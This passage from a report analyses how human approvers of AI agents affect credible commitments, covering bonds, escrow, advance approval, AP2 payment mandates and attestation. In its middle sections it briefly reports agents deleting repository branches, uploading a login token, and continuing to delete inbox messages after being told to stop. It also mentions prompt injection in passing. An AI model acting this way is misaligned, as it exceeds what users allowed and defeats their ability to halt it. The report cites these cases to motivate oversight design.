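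*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to an approver's decision. Participants decided whether to allow imagined requests from an AI agent to share their data, and the researchers trained a system to predict each person's answers from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. The system was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for always guessing "allow".

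| What the model predicted | Result | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Next choice in a psychology experiment (Binz and colleagues) | About 64% probability on the actual choice | 56% without extra training, 57% for specialised models |
| Answers in 19 new studies (Peng and colleagues) | 74.8% closeness | 74.6% with 14 personal facts, 73.4% with none, 62.9% for random answers |
| Permission to share data (Wu, Yang and colleagues) | 85.1% correct | 69.3% for always guessing "allow" |

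The three results use different measures, so they can be compared only within each row. The last row suggests that a person's past permission decisions can be quite informative. The system's accuracy was 66.9% without any of them, lower than always guessing "allow", and 77.7% with decisions on one to four of the agent's earlier requests.

When the system predicted "allow", it was right 92.8% of the time, which is the figure that matters to a counterpart. In the trust game from the section on prediction, Alice needed an approval rate above 83.3%. If she faced people like these participants, she would lose money by trusting all of them, since only 69.3% of their answers were "allow". If she trusted only those the system predicted would consent, she would gain about $11,400 on average each time, before paying for the forecast. Using odds prediction to screen approvers in this way works only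 if owners do not adjust their approvers in response.

The test conditions were favourable, though, because Wu, Yang and colleagues counted only the answers "always share" and "never share" and left out requests that people wanted to judge case by case. Participants disagreed most over sensitive data. They split almost evenly over sharing account credentials but largely agreed about sharing their music history. The system's most confident forecasts, which covered 26% of the requests, were 94.4% accurate. Accuracy on the rest was about 82%.

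Refusals are harder to forecast when they are rarer. Suppose the system had the same error rates with an approver who refuses 3% of proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would correctly flag about 25 of her 30 refusals, but it would also flag about 144 proposals she would accept. Only 15% of its warnings would be right. A counterpart that heeded every warning would give up nearly six deals she would have accepted for each refusal it avoided.

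Asking the approver in advance is not fully reliable either. Before the simulated day, Yan's participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. For those who then approved every action themselves, the outcome matched their earlier preference about 75% of the time. They had no reason to mislead anyone, but people may see a request differently when it arrives in the middle of a task.

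### The approver compared with a neural network

The agents that people now supervise are much harder to read than a short program like DUPOC, because their behavior depends on a neural network with billions of numerical settings, called weights. A counterpart that has the weights can check whether two copies are identical, as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program would, but it can't tell by reading them how the network will respond to a new offer.

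Even the companies that train these networks do not know everything their agents will do. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went beyond what a user wanted. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers who supervise agents had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for.

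A network can also give different answers to the same question. Yan had a language model classify 20 software tools by what they could do, ten times each. The model gave the same answer every time for the ten tools with clear descriptions, but its answers about what the tool did changed between runs for five of the ten ambiguous ones. Ambiguous cases are hard to predict whether a person or a network decides them.

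A counterpart that insists on proof will therefore usually refuse to deal with such an agent even if no person has to approve its actions. A counterpart that accepts good odds loses less when an approver is added than the comparison with source code suggests, because the agent's cooperation was already uncertain. Suppose tests show that a network proposes cooperation 95% of the time, and its approver consents to 97% of those proposals. The system then cooperates about 92% of the time, and the counterpart's average payoff from cooperating falls from 1.85 without the approver to 1.76 with her.

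The network still has a great advantage in predictability over a human approver, because a counterpart with the weights can run a copy of it. The counterpart can give the copy the same unusual offer 1,000 times and estimate how often the network accepts, to within about three percentage points, whereas a human approver would remember being asked. If the copy gets the same random numbers and inputs as the network, the counterpart can even predict the network's decision exactly.

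This advantage is greatest for rare, high-stakes commitments, where an approver's record contains the fewest decisions. But it requires the counterpart to have access to the agent's instructions, tools and current information as well as its weights, and to know that the owner will use this version for the real deal. If the owner keeps these private, the counterpart has to judge the network by its past behavior, much as it judges the approver.

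Access also helps the counterpart detect secret changes. If an owner alters the agent's instructions, the counterpart could compare the altered agent with the one it tested, but it cannot check a human approver this way.

### Whether AI delegates are more reliable

If owners replaced human approvers with AI systems, counterparts might find the replacements more dependable. Anthropic's experiment offers some support for this. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. The check did equally well in long and short sessions, so fatigue did not affect it.

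Results from real use were similar but less pronounced. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their approval mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

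An automated check can still misjudge what someone has agreed to. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might, for example, treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. A delegate deciding whether a counterpart had met the terms of a deal could make the same kind of mistake.

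These experiments measured whether a system would apply a safety rule consistently, which is only part of keeping a commitment. Neither the AI check nor the human testers had anything to gain from breaking a promise. An AI delegate instructed to maximize its owner's payoff might defect more reliably than a person who felt bound by a promise.

Agents also don't always follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Software outside the agent could have blocked each deletion until she approved it, however the agent interpreted her instruction.

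## Arrangements that keep the approver and a credible commitment

An owner has options between an approver who can refuse at the last minute and no approver at all. The approver can decide earlier or publish her decision rule, and the owner can arrange for a refusal to cancel both sides' actions or to cost money. The table lists five arrangements, which an owner can combine.

| Arrangement | When the approver decides | What the counterpart can check | What the owner gives up |
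|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Before the program meets the counterpart | The program and her signature on it | Her judgement of the particular case |
| Published rule | After the program proposes | The rule and her record | Secrecy about what she will accept |
| Joint execution | After the program proposes | That neither action can take effect alone | Time, and any fee for holding the actions back |
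| Bond | After the program proposes | The deposit | Money whenever she refuses |
| Conditional disclosure | After the program proposes | The facts the owner reveals | Some private information |

### Approving the program in advance

If the approver reads and signs the program before it meets a counterpart and has no say afterwards, the counterpart can read the program, check her signature, and treat the approved system as a program again. Whatever the program proposes now takes effect, so the step in the proof that failed when a person had to consent holds. Two DUPOCs therefore cooperate, and each owner gets a payoff of 2.

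This works only if the approver can't withdraw her signature. If she can cancel it until the program acts, she still has a veto, and the owner can still secretly tell her to use it. The approval therefore needs a fixed term, and the counterpart has to check that it hasn't expired.

The approver's task is also harder, because she has to judge how the program would behave with every counterpart it might meet, rather than judge one deal. Even specialists get this wrong. When Critch and colleagues asked computer scientists how two DUPOCs would treat each other, most answered incorrectly. An approver who went by appearances might choose CUPOD, which looks friendlier but defects against copies of itself.

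The approver can make her decision easier by approving the program only for certain kinds of deal, up to a certain amount, and having it refer everything else to her. No person can stop a deal within those limits. The counterpart can read the limits in the code, so it knows before it commits whether its deal depends on a person. The approver loses little on routine deals, since people accept nearly all routine requests anyway.

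### Publishing the approver's rule

An approver who publishes her rule still decides each case, so the counterpart needs some reason to believe she will follow it. The "cooperative affidavit" that Critch and colleagues sketch for institutions suggests how much evidence this might take. Representatives of two institutions thoroughly inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel, and attach their findings to a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate. Members of each institution read the statement, conclude that the other will cooperate, and cooperate for that reason, so the prediction comes true.

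Unlike a contract, the affidavit adds no means of enforcement, so it works only if each institution would already cooperate on learning that the other was going to. A single approver who is free to refuse doesn't meet this requirement, because she can believe the statement and still refuse. An institution might meet it more easily if no one person could change its decision. For an approved system, the inspectors would have to examine both the approver and anyone who could give her private instructions.

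Revealing inner workings can also backfire. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions that cooperate mainly because they know little about each other may start to defect once they know more. Such institutions are like CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to first adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will.

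A published rule also has to be clear enough for others to apply. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, a language model applies strategies written in prose. The nine strategies totaled only about 500 words. Glass had two more models judge all 81 pairings, and one agreed with the first model on 79 of them and the other on 78. The disagreements were all about borderline questions, such as whether a strategy was too generous to players who keep everything.

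Six of the nine strategies were weakly dominated, meaning another strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The other three all made sharing depend on what the recipient's strategy would do. This suggests that an owner whose rule others can read should make it conditional, but two conditional rules can still clash. One of the three strategies refused to share with anyone who shared unconditionally, because such players reward those who take. Another treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Both shared with the winning strategy, but they took from each other. Two approvers with rules like these would block each other's deals, even though both meant to reward cooperation.

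Glass also found an ambiguity in the winning strategy, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When two copies meet, the text allows either both to share or neither to share. The model chose sharing, probably because whoever wrote such a rule would want that. An approver should not rely on this generous reading. She could state that she will consent if the only remaining obstacle is that each side is waiting for the other.

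The game has no approver who might depart from her document, and Glass notes that misrepresented strategies would change how the game works. A published rule is therefore most useful alongside something that deters the approver from departing from it.

### Holding both actions until both sides approve

Under joint execution, a refusal by either approver leaves both sides defecting, so an owner gains nothing by secretly telling the approver to refuse. The approver keeps her veto until the end and can use it for any reason. The counterpart can check that it won't be left cooperating alone, though it can't be sure that the deal will go ahead.

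The two charitable funds from the start of this report could each send their $10,000 to an escrow agent, a third party that holds the money until certain conditions are met. If both boards approve, the agent sends everything to climate work. If either board refuses, the agent returns the money and each fund cleans its own streets, so neither fund pays for climate work without the other.

Escrow works better for money and digital goods than for information, because the recipient can't return information after reading it. An escrow agent also can't hold a promise not to do something, but an approver who can only refuse actions couldn't break such a promise anyway.

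A slow approver can still cost the counterpart money, even when the escrow works perfectly. Suppose the counterpart has committed to sell at 100 and the approver has a day to decide, by which time the market price is equally likely to be 110 or 90. She consents if the price is 110, which saves her side 10, and refuses if it is 90, because her side can buy for less elsewhere. The counterpart loses 5 on average compared with selling at the market price. A shorter deadline would reduce the loss, and a fee of 5 would cover it.

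If nobody can hold the actions back, the two sides might gradually give up their freedom to refuse. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe research on "disarmament", in which players take turns verifiably removing some of their own options. Each continues because this leads the other to continue. The players have to check each step and schedule the steps so that nobody gains by stopping. Some games have no such schedule, and finding out whether one exists is NP-hard in general. Cooperation is always attainable if players can also remove particular ways of randomizing. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this kind of removal is more natural for AI, since its developers can commit to new lines of code one at a time.

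### A bond forfeited on refusal

An owner can also deposit a bond that it loses if its approver refuses. With the standard payoffs, a secret refusal raises the owner's payoff from 2 to 3 if the counterpart cooperates and from −1 to 0 if it defects. The gain is 1 in both cases, so a bond of exactly 1 leaves the owner indifferent, and with a larger bond the owner does better if the approver consents.

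The bond must be larger if the owner might refuse without losing it. If a refusal leads to forfeiture with probability f, the owner expects to lose f times the bond, so the bond must be at least 1/f. With an 80% chance of forfeiture, it must be at least 1.25.

If the holder pays the forfeited bond to the counterpart, the payment also covers part of the counterpart's loss. The table shows what happens when the counterpart cooperates and the approver refuses.

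| Bond | Owner's payoff after refusal | Counterpart's payoff after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 |

With a bond of 1, a refusal leaves the counterpart no worse off than if it had never made the deal. With a bond of 3, the counterpart gets 2 whether the approver consents or refuses. With a bond above 3, it would do better if she refused, so it would have a motive to alarm her.

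Unlike advance approval, a bond lets the approver stop a deal that has turned out badly. Suppose cooperating normally costs the owner 1, but the approver discovers at the last minute that it would cost 5. Refusing is then worthwhile even if the owner forfeits a bond of 3. Cooperation brings the counterpart 3, so with this bond the owner gains by refusing only when cooperating would cost it more than the counterpart would gain. In those cases, the two sides together are better off without the deal. Contract law has a similar remedy called expectation damages, which puts the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise.

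A bond works even if the approver is the owner, as long as somebody else holds the money. The holder has to be able to tell whether a refusal broke the agreement, and publishing a rule that lists the deals the approver must accept can help. The main cost falls on owners with honest approvers. If an approver refuses one deal in ten for good reasons, a bond of 3 costs the owner 0.3 per deal on average. An owner who complains to the approver about these losses may teach her to approve deals she should have stopped.

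### Revealing limits on condition that the other side does too

Some deals fail because one side can't safely reveal a fact that would save the deal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first country offers a split without knowing how strong the second country's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little, and a strong second country fights.

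Inspectors could confirm that the second country's army is strong, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the first country would gain 1 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 2 from one on the other place. If each place is equally likely to be the weak point, the first country would lose 0.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would gain 1 for certain. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war.

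Di Giovanni and Clifton let each side make its disclosure depend on the other's commitments. The second country can then admit the inspectors on condition that the first country has bound itself not to attack the weak point. If a player submits anything other than the agreed commitment, the others reveal nothing to it and keep its payoff as low as they can. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that this arrangement can support any outcome the players could reach together, provided each player expects at least as much as it would get under this punishment. Players only need to be able to reveal everything or nothing.

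An approver's minimum is a similar secret. In the earlier bargaining example, a counterpart that knew only that her minimum was between 0 and 60 offered 50, and one deal in six failed. An approver with a minimum of 55 could save the deal by revealing it, but the counterpart would then offer exactly 55. If the counterpart first binds itself to offer 60 to anyone who proves a minimum above 50, she can safely reveal hers. Her side then gains 5, and the counterpart keeps 40 instead of getting nothing.

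This depends on the approver proving her minimum, because one with a minimum of 20 would also like to claim 55 and get 60 instead of 50. Di Giovanni and Clifton assume that nobody can disclose anything false. That is reasonable if her minimum comes from a rival's written offer, which she can show. But if it reflects only what she finds acceptable, nobody can check it.

An owner could also show that an offer is high enough without revealing the minimum. The approver would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of her minimum, which fixes the number without disclosing it. The counterpart would then bind itself to an offer, and a program would report only whether the offer met the minimum. The counterpart could check that she hadn't changed the number after seeing the offer, but she could then refuse only because of price. The counterpart must get only one try. If it could test offers without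 being bound by them, six yes-or-no answers would identify any whole number from 0 to 60.

Reading a program's code can expose its owner's secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or using a secure box. Each AI system would put a copy of itself in the box, where the copies could read each other in full but take no action outside. They would report only what each system had agreed to do and disclose. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. A human approver could not be in the box, but an owner could include the approver's written limits. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that, at the time of writing, neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and the ability to make commitments that this would require.

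### Signed approvals in payment protocols

Payment protocols for AI agents already include a form of advance approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, calls a signed approval a mandate. One mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and another covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. What the user signs depends on whether she is present when the agent makes the purchase.

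| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | The final purchase | Limits on a later purchase |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |
| What the merchant checks | Her approval of this purchase | The agent's signature, and that the goods are within her limits |
| Who judges the particular case | The user | The agent, within her limits |

When the user is present, the merchant receives the means to collect payment only after the user approves. This resembles joint execution up to payment, but the merchant still has to deliver afterwards.

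AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example of a purchase made while the user is absent. The user authorises her agent to buy a particular pair of gold sneakers from one merchant for at most $200 within an hour, and the agent buys them for $199. The limits can also allow a choice of items or set a total budget or a range of payment dates. The specification recommends that this authority expire as soon as the task allows.

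These limits permit the agent to buy but don't oblige it to. If it buys something within them, the merchant can be confident that the user approved the purchase in advance, but can't be sure that the agent will buy anything. To get a conditional commitment, the merchant would need to see that the agent's own program required it to buy once certain conditions held.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software, not a language model, must check the mandates and run the screen on which the user approves them. The merchant can accept a purchase without trusting or reading the agent's program, because it can compare the purchase with the signed limits.

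A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the user's needs can insist that she return to approve the final purchase. This restores her ability to veto the deal at a late stage, but at the merchant's request.

AP2 also allows some selective disclosure. If a user has approved several merchants, the agent reveals only the entry that the current merchant needs to see. The mandate contains fingerprints of the other entries, and dummy fingerprints can hide how many there are. The user's maximum price is in the payment mandate, so the merchant doesn't necessarily see it. But a merchant that processes its own payments might see it, because the processor has to verify that mandate. That merchant could then reject the first purchase and quote a price just below the maximum.

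Much of this is recent. The first version of AP2 was designed for purchases with the user present. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops authentication standards, announced that it would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to develop specifications for purchases by agents. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation that members will evaluate and develop further.

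The card industry is working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for purchases by agents and asked for feedback. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely exchange today. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on an effort to make several companies' systems work together.

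Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, wrote in September that there was still no settled way to confirm who or what was behind an agent's transaction. His World Economic Forum article, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), calls for authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically.

### Proving which program is running

Advance approval of a program gives a counterpart little assurance if the owner can show one program and run another. Di Giovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle to using their own programs. AP2 ties the user's limits to the agent's signing key, but the key identifies only its holder, who could later run different code.

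Hardware attestation is one possible solution. Some processors can load a program into a protected area, compute a fingerprint of it, and sign the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The counterpart checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. If the approver has signed the same fingerprint, the counterpart can confirm that the program she approved is the one running. For a neural network, the fingerprint could cover the weights and instructions, so a counterpart that had tested a copy could confirm that it was dealing with the same version.

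Even when the chip works as intended, attestation shows which program the processor loaded, but not whether the information the owner feeds it is true. The owner may also have physical access to the machine, which makes the chip easier to attack. Attestation can show that a program will wait for a person's approval, but not what that person will decide.

### What the late veto is worth

Advance approval makes a commitment credible because the approver can no longer veto it, even if the deal is bad. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often bad deals arise, how much harm they do, and how many the approver would have caught.

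Suppose one deal in a hundred has a flaw that the program cannot see, and a flawed deal costs the owner K instead of bringing it 2. If the owner relies on advance approval, and the counterpart always cooperates, the owner averages

2 × 0.99 − 0.01K = 1.98 − 0.01K.

If a late veto would make the counterpart refuse to deal, the owner would get 0. Advance approval is then better as long as a flawed deal loses the owner less than 198.

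Joint execution is a stronger alternative. Suppose the approver consents to 97% of sound deals and stops a share h of the flawed ones. Her mistaken refusals lose the owner an average of 0.03 × 1.98, or about 0.059, per deal, while stopping flawed deals saves it 0.01hK. A late veto is therefore better than advance approval if K exceeds about 5.9/h.

| Share of flawed deals the approver stops | Cost of a flawed deal above which a late veto is better |
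|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 11.9 |
| 13.6% | 43.7 |

The last row uses the rate at which paid testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Unless flawed deals are very costly, an approver this inattentive provides so little protection that the owner is better off having her study the program once, while she is fresh, and then letting it run.

Limits on the program's authority cap the loss from a mistake, so a user who sets a $200 limit and approves one merchant can reasonably let the program act without them. A company signing a contract that could bankrupt it has much more reason to keep a late veto, and it can offer joint execution or a bond to make that veto acceptable to the counterpart. But if nobody can hold back both sides' actions and no affordable bond would cover the damage, the company has to choose between making a commitment the counterpart can rely on and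 keeping a last chance to stop a mistake.
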